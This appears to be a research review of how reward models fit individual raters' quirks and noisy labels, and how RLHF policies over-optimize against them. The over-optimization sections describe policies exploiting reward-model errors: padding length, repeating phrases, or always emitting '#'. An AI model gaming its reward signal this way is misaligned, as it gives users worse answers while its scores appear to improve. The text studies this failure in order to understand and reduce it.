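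Suppose Tom rejects a response because of its exclamation mark. The model might give his choice a probability of 0.50 when trained without any of his pairs, 0.60 when trained on his other pairs, and 0.90 when trained on this pair too. Counterfactual memorization is then 0.40, of which 0.10 comes from learning Tom's habit and 0.30 from memorizing his choice on this pair. Only the habit would affect predictions on new prompts that resemble his, but the measure combines the two.

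Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that splitting by rater could confuse differences between pairs with differences between people. They consider this unlikely because memorization varies much more among one rater's pairs than from rater to rater. This is a good reason to doubt that a few unusual people account for most of the memorization, but it is a poor test for quirks, which affect only some of a rater's choices.

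Suppose every rater has a different quirk that decides one pair in twenty. Because the model has learned the quirks, memorization is 0.40 on those pairs and 0.05 on the rest. Every rater then has the same average, 0.0675, so all the variation in memorization is within raters, even though the quirks cause all of it.

Random error is another reason to favor the authors' reply. The held-out probability is an average over only five models. If the probability typically varies by 0.2 between models, the average has a standard error of about 0.09. This error makes pairs by the same rater look more different than they are, but much of it averages out over all of a rater's pairs.

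A different split would separate the two sources without requiring more training runs. For each conversation, researchers could divide the 25 models into three groups:

- Five models train without the rater.
- Five train on the rater's other conversations but not this one.
- Fifteen train on the conversation too.

The rise from the first group to the second measures what the model learned about the rater, and the rise from the second to the third measures what it stored from the conversation. The split must keep conversations whole because each later prompt includes the earlier turns. Each model would train on about 60 percent of the pairs instead of 80. In the second group, an average Community Alignment rater would still contribute about 130 pairs, compared with 30 for a PRISM rater, so Community Alignment gives a model more chance to learn a rater's habits.

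A rise from the first group to the second could reflect the rater's favorite subject rather than the rater's taste. Researchers could check this by replacing the rater's other conversations with other people's conversations on the same subjects. Eldagla and colleagues did not find distinctive personal tastes in these data sets, which suggests the rise would be small on average, though a rare quirk could still have a large effect on a few pairs.

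Community Alignment also contains 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people judged the same replies. This overlap limits how much one vote can change the best-fitting probability. If ten votes on two replies split seven to three, the best-fitting probability for the minority's choice is 0.30. Without one of the three dissenting votes, it would be 2/9, or about 0.22, so that vote adds only about 0.08. A vote on a pair that nobody else judged has no such limit.

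The results may also depend on model size. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, using ten subsets, with each pair left out of two of them. The larger model memorized slightly more, and its results correlated strongly with the smaller one's. This is evidence that the pattern holds for small models, but many reward models are far larger. The study also didn't cover DPO.

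The links between features and memorization are also correlational. A short chosen response may be hard to predict because it is short, or because people choose short responses for reasons that differ from case to case. An experiment could settle this by changing a response's length while keeping its content, then measuring memorization again.

### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, and some of its peculiarities exist before it is trained on any rater's choices. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored "love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama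 3.2 scored "freedom" highest.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely with 54 versions of the question. It used psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words about communion (relationships with others), such as "love" and "friends". When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training to follow instructions.

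The public reward models could also have differed in their preference data or training methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical pairs and settings. On a data set of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Since both models learned from the same choices, no rater's quirk could explain the remaining gap.

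More training data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, which became small at around 100,000 pairs from another data set. But reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, still differed from both after that much training. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a striking gap, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too. These tests used one-word answers, so they may exaggerate how much such leanings matter when a model compares two full responses.

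A developer who suspects that a reward model has picked up a rater's quirk could therefore train a second base model on the same choices. If only one of the two resulting reward models penalizes exclamation marks, the quirk is more likely to come from its base model than from Tom. If both do, the choices are the most likely source, though the two base models may have learned the same pattern from similar text.

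Counterfactual memorization partly avoids this problem. All of Verhoeven and colleagues' models started from Llama, so a leaning that came from Llama is present whether or not a rater's data is included, and much of it cancels in the subtraction. The base model can still affect which votes have to be memorized. If a rater prefers an answer about love to one about freedom, that vote would probably fit the leanings of a model built on Llama less well than those of one built on Gemma, and would then count as more memorized in the Llama-based model.

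## Models that are told who the rater is

A reward model can normally learn a rater's quirk only if something in the text indicates who is judging. A model that is given the rater's ID doesn't need such clues. If the ID improves predictions of a rater's new judgments, that rater must have habits that are stable enough to learn and not shared by all other raters. Geva and colleagues ran this kind of test with annotator IDs in 2019, but their annotators had written the examples. Later experiments used people who only judged texts, which is closer to what raters of chatbot responses do.

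### Four versions of the same input

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to predict how particular people would label a text. It combined five published data sets labeled by raters from the United States.

| Task | Texts | Raters | Labels | Labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 50 |
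| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 49 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,050 | about 350 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 41 |

Raters judged safety as yes, unsure or no, and everything else on a five-point scale. The model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with an output layer like a reward model's. The researchers trained it separately on four versions of the input: the text alone; the text with the rater's race, age group, gender and education; the text with the rater's ID number; and the text with all of these.

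They scored the predictions by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the separate labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. If 80 percent of labels were "not offensive at all", a model that always predicted this would be right 80 percent of the time, but its macro F1 over five labels would be only 0.18. Most scores in the experiment were between about 0.2 and 0.5, and even the best were far from the maximum of 1. The table shows how each addition changed the score compared with using the text alone.

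| Added to the text | Familiar raters, new texts | Unseen raters |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Small gain | Almost none |
| Rater ID | Much larger gain | Almost none |
| Both | About the same as the ID alone | Almost none |

An ID can't help with an unseen rater, because the model has never trained on that ID. The failure of the demographic description is more informative. If the model had learned, for example, that older people find the same email more polite than younger people do, it could have applied this to an older rater it hadn't seen.

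Orlikowski and colleagues compared the predicted spread of ratings for each text with the actual spread. Adding the rater's ID brought the two much closer on texts that raters disagreed on a lot and made little difference on the others. A smaller experiment on two of the tasks with another model, Mistral 7B, gave the same ranking of the inputs.

### When a description works like a name

Demographics did help somewhat with familiar raters, and Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using them to recognize individuals. The four demographic attributes allow more than 2,000 combinations, but only 261 people rated intimacy. The most common profile, a white woman aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, fits 16 of them. Many other profiles fit only one person and so identify that person as an ID would.

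The researchers therefore compared raters with unique profiles to raters with the most common profiles. Adding demographics gave the largest gains for the unique profiles and no consistent gain for the common ones. Real demographic patterns should have helped more with the common profiles, because the model had much more data on them. In the sentiment data, the 86 people who share the most common profile supply about 3,500 labels, at 41 each, while a person with a unique profile supplies only 41.

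Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had more distinctive experiences, which affect their judgments more. The test on unseen raters can't rule this out, since a profile that belongs to one person can't appear in both the training and the test data. But the simpler explanation is that the model recognizes individual raters, given how much it gained from their IDs.

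Adding demographics to the ID brought no further gain, but this is weaker evidence. With an ID, the model can already learn everything stable about a familiar rater, including whatever the rater shares with a demographic group. The demographics would then be redundant whether or not group patterns exist.

PRISM also includes descriptions of its participants. If a reward model predicts their choices better when given those descriptions, researchers would need to make a similar comparison before concluding that the model had learned what groups of people prefer.

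### Habits with the scale

An earlier method identified the rater to the model with a rater embedding, a list of numbers that represents the rater and is adjusted during training. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds with BERT and two related models. The annotator embedding is a separate list for each person. For the annotation embedding, each possible label has its own list, and a person is represented by the average of the lists for the labels they gave to other examples.

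The model multiplies the embedding by a weight that depends on both the text and the rater, so the rater can matter more for some texts than for others. It then adds the result to its representation of the start of the text, which it uses to make its prediction. These additions increased the models' size by less than 1 percent.

The table shows the accuracy of the smaller BERT model, in percent, on the five data sets with more than 50 annotators each.

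| Data set | Familiar, text only | Familiar, annotation embedding | Familiar, annotator embedding | Unseen, text only | Unseen, annotation embedding | Unseen, annotator embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Emotions | 63.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Which text is funnier | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| Inference | 40.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
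| Sentiment | 47.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 43.9 | 37.0 | 40.8 |

Deng and colleagues report significant improvements on six of their eight data sets. The three data sets missing from the table had fewer than ten annotators each. In one of them, Friends QIA, the three annotators disagreed on only four of about 5,600 examples, so there was almost nothing for the embeddings to learn. The gain on hate speech was small. On the humor and inference data, the larger version of RoBERTa did slightly better without embeddings. For unseen annotators, embeddings brought no real gain on any data set and considerably lowered accuracy on sentiment.

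The annotation embedding is an average over a person's labels and contains nothing about the texts that received them, so it can convey only how often the person uses each label. Yet it raised accuracy on sentiment by almost 16 points. The models therefore learned how each rater uses the scale, such as how often they call a tweet "very negative", and these habits are much of what distinguishes the raters.

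Habits of that kind, like the generosity that PEBS measured in PRISM ratings, mostly cancel in preference data, where a rater compares two responses. Annotators also gave ratings in Orlikowski's five tasks, one of which used the same sentiment data, so part of the gain from IDs there probably comes from these habits too. The humor data are closer to preference data because annotators chose the funnier of two texts or called a tie. The best gain there was about 4 points. The annotation embedding alone gave 2.5 points, perhaps because some people call more ties than others.

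A model may also fail to use an ID that would help it. When Deng and colleagues added the annotator's ID to the text, BERT's accuracy on sentiment fell from 47.1 to 39.2 percent. Two years later, Llama 3 performed better on the same data when the text included an ID.

### Shared features, personal weights

To predict choices between responses, a model needs to represent what each rater values in them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a reward model that does this in two parts. The first part measures several features of a response and is the same for everyone. The second is a set of weights for each rater, which determine how much each feature counts:

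score for rater h = w_h1 × feature 1 + w_h2 × feature 2 + …

Bose and colleagues' LoRe, developed at about the same time, has the same design.

A model might learn two features, thoroughness and directness. Of the two answers about boiling an egg, the short one would score 1 for thoroughness and 3 for directness, and the long one would score 4 and 1.

| | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on directness | Score of short answer | Score of long answer | Probability of choosing the long answer |
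|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| Farah | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.20 |

Joel and Farah make opposite choices even though the model represents the answers the same way for both. A pooled model trained on equal numbers of their choices could at best predict the average probability, 0.54, which is a poor prediction for either rater.

During training, the model learns the features and every rater's weights together, using the raters' IDs. To add a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression. The number of features affects how easily the model can learn individual quirks. If there are only a few, the model has to use them for differences that matter across many raters. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many, it can turn into a separate reward model for each rater.

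Telling a model who the rater is improves its accuracy only if some raters are more likely to choose one option and others the other. Suppose three people would choose A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. A model that isn't told who the rater is does best by always predicting A, which is right 53 percent of the time. A model that is told can predict B for the third person and be right 80 percent of the time. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, both models would predict A for everyone and be right equally often.

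Barreto and colleagues tested their design on simulated raters. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as length and number of adverbs, and each simulated rater either liked or disliked each feature. They then built reward models from Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter language model from Google, and tested them on 500 simulated raters who weren't in the training data.

They varied the amount of disagreement by changing the probability that a person likes each feature. At 0.5, any set of tastes is as common as its exact opposite, so a pooled model can't do better than guessing on new people. Raising the probability towards 1 made people more alike, and the pooled model did much better. The accuracy of the reward-features model hardly changed, as long as it had at least 32 features.

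The next table gives the model's accuracy for new simulated raters when each had a 70 percent chance of liking any given feature. The model had trained on 60 other simulated raters.

| Choices from the new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The pooled model was right 62.6 percent of the time in the same setting, so personalizing made predictions worse with five choices or fewer. Shrinking new people's weights towards the average, as PEBS does with ratings, might prevent this. Most of the benefit came within the first 30 choices, although the figure at 30 choices has a margin of error of almost 8 points. Real people would probably need to make more choices, because the simulated people never made mistakes.

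Barreto and colleagues took the pooled model's internal features and fitted a new final layer for each new person from ten choices. Accuracy was 62.9 percent, essentially no better than without personalization. They conclude that features learned without rater IDs don't capture how people differ. But the new layer had 1,024 weights to fit from ten choices, compared with 32 in the reward-features model. The pooled model's features may capture the relevant differences, and ten choices may be too few to fit weights that use them.

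The researchers also tested the design with existing reward models in place of raters, eight for one data set and ten for another. Each was trained on human preferences, so it represents the average taste of some group. After removing pairs on which the reward models mostly agreed, the researchers trained on the choices of all but one reward model, then adapted to the last using 50 of its choices. The reward-features model did at least as well as the pooled model in most cases. This is only indirect evidence about individual people, who may differ more in taste than groups do but are also less consistent than a reward model.

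### Why more raters help more than more choices

Barreto and colleagues also analyzed how well a training set represents the wider population. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs. For a given model, the average loss on these pairs differs from the population's average loss by a random error with variance

(W / n + B) / m,

where W is how much the loss varies between one rater's pairs and B is how much the average loss varies between raters. Collecting more pairs from the same people shrinks only the W term.

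If the corresponding standard deviations are 0.2 within raters and 0.1 between them, then 40 raters with 1,000 pairs each give a typical error of about 0.016. Collecting 25,000 pairs from each rater leaves the error at about 0.016, while spreading the original 40,000 pairs over 4,000 raters cuts it to about 0.002. A pool the size of InstructGPT's could therefore misrepresent other people's preferences even with unlimited data from the same raters and a model that memorized no votes.

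### Features that a person can read

The features in Barreto's model are unlabeled numbers, so a developer can see that a rater has unusual weights but not what the rater likes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to find features and a language model to describe them, as Verhoeven and colleagues did. They train the autoencoder on the difference between numerical representations of the two responses in each pair. It learns 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair. A regression then estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

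In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, and an optimistic framing raised it by 12. Making the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances, instead of giving a firm recommendation, changed it by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant. An average near zero could mean that raters were indifferent or that their opposite tastes cancelled out.

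Separate weights for each rater can distinguish these cases. Movva and colleagues learned weights for subjective features from a few examples per rater in Community Alignment, and report that the weights improved predictions of the raters' other choices. Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from personal adjustments on the same data set. Both results could be right if raters differ on a few features that decide only a small share of choices, since a method that concentrates on those features is less affected by noise. The conflict is still a reason not to expect large gains from personalization on this data set.

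Movva and colleagues also found that PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differ more in topics and values, so the two data sets can reveal different tastes. To find Tom's quirk, the autoencoder would need pairs in which only one response has an exclamation mark, and enough of them for one of its 32 features to represent punctuation. Otherwise his choices might look like a mild dislike of something broader, such as an informal tone.

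### With the ID and without it

If rater IDs improve predictions on new texts, that is good evidence that raters have stable habits and that a model can learn them. That doesn't show that a model trained without IDs learns the same habits. In Orlikowski's safety data, for example, almost every rater judged all 350 conversations, so the text of a conversation contains no information about who is judging it. The ID improved predictions there, but a model given only the text had no way to apply one person's habits to that person's new judgments. With about 100 labels on each conversation, it couldn't fit any one person's label without getting others wrong.

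Preference data lie somewhere between that case and Geva's. If raters write their own prompts and nobody else judges the same pair, a model that isn't given rater IDs may be able to recognize some raters or memorize individual votes.

A small gain from IDs doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned individual raters' quirks either. Suppose Tom, who dislikes exclamation marks, writes all his prompts about sourdough and no other rater mentions it. A pooled model can then learn to penalize exclamation marks in answers about sourdough, so telling it that Tom is the rater would add nothing. The 2019 results are consistent with this, since the ID brought no significant gain on CommonsenseQA, the data set on which BERT was best at recognizing annotators.

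So researchers have to test the pooled model itself, but a model with IDs can help them decide what to look for. If it gives Tom an unusually large negative weight on exclamation marks, they could write new pairs of responses that differ only in exclamation marks and attach them to prompts like Tom's and prompts like other raters'. They could then use these pairs to compare two pooled models, one trained with Tom's choices and one without. If only the first penalizes exclamation marks, and mainly after prompts like Tom's, it has learned his quirk.

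### When fitting one person is the aim

A personal assistant is trained to learn its user's taste, so it should give Farah short answers and leave out exclamation marks for Tom. The same preference is a fault when the model learns it from a contractor and applies it to other people's answers. Fitting Ines's misclick would be a mistake even in her own assistant, and with only ten choices to learn from, one slip could noticeably distort her weights.

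A developer may also not want a model to learn everything a user consistently prefers. Movva and colleagues suggest personalizing only selected features, so that someone can get paragraphs instead of bullet points without also getting answers that echo their political views. Popular preferences can be unwanted too. On LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, and the winning response was often toxic. Relabeling the harmful examples improved a reward model's safety score by 37 percent without reducing its general performance.

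Rater IDs might help keep quirks out of an assistant meant for everyone. In the earlier example where Tom judges half of the cooking prompts, a model with IDs could capture the penalty on exclamation marks in Tom's weights and leave the other raters' weights on them near zero. The developer could then score responses with the median rater's weights, so exclamation marks would have almost no effect. This wouldn't work if Tom had judged every cooking prompt, because the data wouldn't show what other raters prefer on those prompts. Using the median would also discard Farah's preference for short answers if most raters preferred long ones, so the developer would still have to decide which minority tastes to keep.

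## AlpacaFarm: what inconsistent raters do to the trained assistant

A reward model that has fitted raters' mistakes harms users only if those mistakes change the policy. Pan and colleagues argue that they do, because training a policy to earn high scores amplifies the reward model's errors. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test, comparing policies trained on choices from more and less consistent raters. The AlpacaFarm tools, from Stanford, use language models in place of human raters to make such experiments cheap.

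### Simulated raters who change their minds

The starting policy was Meta's LLaMA 7B language model, fine-tuned on 10,000 example responses. Human and simulated raters then judged pairs of its responses to another 10,000 instructions.

The human raters were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 34 applicants, the researchers kept the 16 who agreed with them most often on a 25-question test, and later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. As with OpenAI's contractors, this screening probably selected raters who were more alike than members of the general public.

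The 13 simulated raters were three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003) given different prompts. The prompts varied in their examples and format, and two of them asked the model to prefer long or short responses. To imitate people who contradict themselves, Dubois and colleagues also replaced half of the choices with coin tosses, which flips 25 percent of all choices.

AlpacaFarm measures inconsistency by how often a further judgment on a pair differs from the majority of three others, and calls this the variance. It would be 0.5 for raters who choose at random and 0 for raters who always agree.

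| Source of the choices | Variance | Over-optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% of choices flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

To see over-optimization, the researchers optimized harder for the reward model's scores, including by running PPO for longer and by using best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. With human choices or the noisy simulated ones, the policy's win rate against Davinci003 rose and then fell, while its reward-model scores kept climbing. PPO policies did best after 40 to 80 of 390 training steps. With choices from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate didn't fall.

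### Flips mattered more than differences in taste

A further experiment used best-of-n sampling to separate the two kinds of inconsistency. Over-optimization was strongest with both flips and 13 raters, and it also seemed to occur when flips were added to the single GPT-4 prompt. Neither version without flips showed it. In this experiment, label noise caused most of the over-optimization, and differences between raters caused little by themselves. This would be expected if the differences mostly average out, as Tom's dislike of exclamation marks does when his pairs have nothing else in common.

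Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistency partly explains over-optimization on human choices, but their figures imply that it can't be the whole explanation. If the simulated raters split in the same proportion on every pair, a variance of 0.26 means that each rater picks the more popular response 80 percent of the time. Flipping 25 percent of choices lowers this to 65 percent and raises the variance to 0.43, which matches the measured value. Flipping 17.5 percent would give a variance of about 0.39, higher than the crowdworkers' 0.35, yet the researchers saw no over-optimization when they tried it. Something else about the human choices probably contributed, such as errors that followed a pattern.

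### Which policy people preferred

The researchers also had crowdworkers compare four policies with Davinci003:

| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Trained with PPO on human choices | 55% |
| Trained with PPO on the single GPT-4 prompt's choices | 50% |
| Before preference training | 44% |
| Trained with PPO on the noisy simulated choices | 43% |

Dubois and colleagues conclude that a consistent rater is better for training a policy that people will use, and the noisy pool is better for studying how training goes wrong. But the comparison doesn't isolate consistency, because the noisy pool also included two weaker models, whose preferences may differ more from people's. PPO on the noisy choices raised the win rate from 36.7 to 46.8 percent when the simulated raters judged without flips. So the policy had learned a good deal about what the simulated raters preferred despite the flips,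 but people didn't like the result any better than the original.

The best policy was trained on the preferences of crowdworkers, who were much less consistent than GPT-4. That policy had an advantage, because people from the same pool judged the policies and so shared any biases in the training data. For example, the crowdworkers picked the longer response 62 percent of the time. The average response grew from 278 characters in the starting policy to 637 after PPO. A mild shared bias like Joel's can thus become a strong one in the policy, although some of the extra length may have been useful.

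### How optimization finds the faults

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain why choosing high scores also selects for errors. Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given score,

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(error)],

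where V is the variance, in the usual statistical sense. If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in score is real. If the error varies a quarter as much as quality, 80 percent is.

This kind of error makes optimization less effective, but quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the errors take another form, such as rare but very large ones. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that the reward model scores above everything else, and that such responses are bad. The phrase appears among the candidates for 1.6 percent of prompts with best-of-16 sampling and 64 percent with best-of-1,024, and the reward model picks a response containing it whenever it appears. A test on ordinary pairs would rarely reveal the fault.

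Flipped labels could create faults like this, because a model that fits a flipped label has to learn to reward something in the worse response. It could learn to reward the phrase even if no rater likes it.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence that the faults are arbitrary. They trained groups of five reward models on the same choices, changing only the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. The five models disagreed much more about the policy's responses when 25 percent of the training labels were false. Their disagreement also grew about 2.5 times during PPO when the policy trained on the models' average score, so the policy moved towards responses on which the models' errors differed.

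Their remedy subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = average of the five scores − λ × variance of the five scores.

Suppose four models give a response 2 and the fifth gives it 7. The average is 3, which beats a response that all five score at 2. With λ = 0.5, the penalty lowers the first response's score to 1, so it loses. In best-of-n sampling with false labels, averaging the scores still led to over-optimization, but adding the penalty or using the lowest of the five scores prevented it. Final quality improved by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model with false labels and about 30 percent without them.

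The penalty works when each model has a different fault. Like weight averaging, it would do little about a quirk that all the models had learned.

Coste and colleagues' policies also show that an over-optimized response may bear little resemblance to any rater's taste. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with a single reward model named the right one and then repeated, in slightly different words, that it was a major hub. The policy had no individual raters to copy, because one large reward model had made all the choices in this experiment before the random flips.

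### Over-optimization with perfectly consistent labels

Inconsistent raters aren't necessary for over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their only judge, and it always chose the response it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these choices and then optimized policies against them. Measured by the judge's own scores, quality rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

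quality gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data generally reduced the problem.

Training the reward model for four passes instead of one made no difference to the policy's quality, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially. Repeated passes give a reward model more opportunity to memorize its training pairs, but these labels contained no slips to memorize. The result might be different with human choices.

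Later work with AlpacaFarm's data suggests the same. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) relabeled 20,000 of its pairs with a single reward model, and PPO still led to over-optimization. The over-optimization began earlier than on a larger data set, which the paper attributes to the reward model's lower accuracy. Coste and colleagues, however, found over-optimization hard to observe in best-of-n sampling without label flips, even with 12,500 responses per prompt, though some individual reward models showed it.

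AlpacaFarm's consistent rater therefore probably delayed over-optimization rather than preventing it. The test also used the same GPT-4 prompt to supply the training preferences and to judge the policy, so a policy that drifted towards GPT-4's quirks would have appeared to keep improving.

### How much noise a policy can tolerate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of false labels over a wider range of error rates. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and hold conversations. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct choices and judged the results. The researchers made between 5 and 50 percent of the choices false and recorded how often the trained model beat the original.

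Below 30 percent noise, each additional ten points of noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the original model more than half the time when 45 percent of labels were false, but lost more often than not at 50 percent.

The steepening is consistent with random swaps, because the number of votes needed to detect a close preference grows ever faster as the noise approaches 50 percent. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) helps explain why training can help even when many labels are wrong. It proves that a policy can improve as long as the learned reward ranks responses in the correct order, and random swaps of fewer than half the labels preserve that order if there are enough data.

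Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three kinds of noise: random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and random errors in the judge's score for each response. At the same overall rate, all three were similarly harmful. None of them favoured a particular feature of the text, so the result doesn't apply to a rater like Tom or to a shared bias.

Strengthening the KL penalty didn't help, and sometimes made the policy worse. Discarding close pairs helped with the second and third kinds of noise, even when it removed more than half the data. But the researchers identified the close pairs using the reward model that also defined the correct answers. A developer has no such model, so they would have to estimate which pairs are close.

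The newest work asks how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the policy as choosing among responses whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that

quality gain ≤ σ √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)]),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimization. More data raises the limit slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by about 11 percent.

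The limit is the same whether choices are consistent or noisy. Noise affects how close a policy is guaranteed to get to that limit, but the guaranteed gain still grows in the same way with data and KL divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, formulas of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in quality. The noise in this model is independent across comparisons, so the result covers slips like Ines's but not habits like Tom's.

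### Whether the policy repeats its preference data

A policy might also memorize preference data more literally and reproduce the responses in it. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google with code-completion models in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*. They generated 6,554 short Python programs that used an invented library, so the policy couldn't have seen them before. They inserted file paths containing made-up names into some of the programs, to stand in for private information.

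They counted an example as memorized if the trained model, given the surrounding code, produced the missing part almost exactly and a control model that hadn't trained on these examples did not. "Almost exactly" meant an edit distance of at most 10 percent, roughly the share of characters that would have to change. The table compares three ways of using the examples.

| How the examples entered training | Ordinary code reproduced | File paths reproduced |
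|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Identity preference optimization, 2-billion-parameter model | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Identity preference optimization, 7-billion-parameter model | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, but aims for a limited gap between the two responses. The study didn't test DPO. Its comparison is also imperfect because the IPO policies were Gemma models and the others were built on Gemini Nano. IPO's much higher rate appears only for ordinary code, since the IPO policies reproduced hardly any file paths.

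Pappu and colleagues also tracked examples from the other stages of RLHF. Of 319 pieces of code that a model had memorized in its initial fine-tuning, 43 to 47 percent were still memorized after reinforcement learning. The policy memorized fewer than 0.5 percent of the prompts used only for reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes. The memorization rate for reward-model data stayed low with larger models and with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

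The reward model had learned to give clearly higher scores to the file paths labeled good than to those labeled bad, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the low rate. But in reinforcement learning, the policy receives a score only for text it has written itself. If a line has 20 tokens (words or word fragments) and the policy gives each a probability of 0.3, it will write that line about three times in 100 billion attempts. The reward model's high score for the line will therefore almost never affect training. IPO doesn't depend on the policy writing the preferred text, because that text is part of its training data.

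### Copying a text and copying a taste

A policy can pick up a preference much more easily than it can pick up the text of the training examples. When Pappu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, one policy ended up always printing "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40 to 50 percent of the lines in the ordinary code examples, all of which had positive labels. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores. The policy had copied almost none of the examples, but it exaggerated a pattern that many of them shared.

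Tom's dislike of exclamation marks is more like the "#" than a line of code. A policy already writes some responses with exclamation marks and some without, so reinforcement learning can quickly shift it towards whichever kind scores higher. So the 0.9 percent rate is not evidence that a rater's quirk would fail to reach the policy.

If the reward model has stored Ines's misclick only as a high score for one particular text, the policy will probably never write that text, and the error will do no harm. The misclick matters if fitting it also raises the scores of other responses, which seems to happen when many labels are false. A direct method such as IPO or DPO trains the policy itself on the mistaken vote, which raises the probability of the worse response relative to the better one.

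None of these experiments traced one real person's choices through to a trained policy. Pappu and colleagues assigned their labels by rule, and AlpacaFarm compared whole pools of raters. Researchers could test whether Tom's quirk reaches users by training policies against reward models fitted with and without his choices, then counting the exclamation marks in the policies' answers to new cooking questions.
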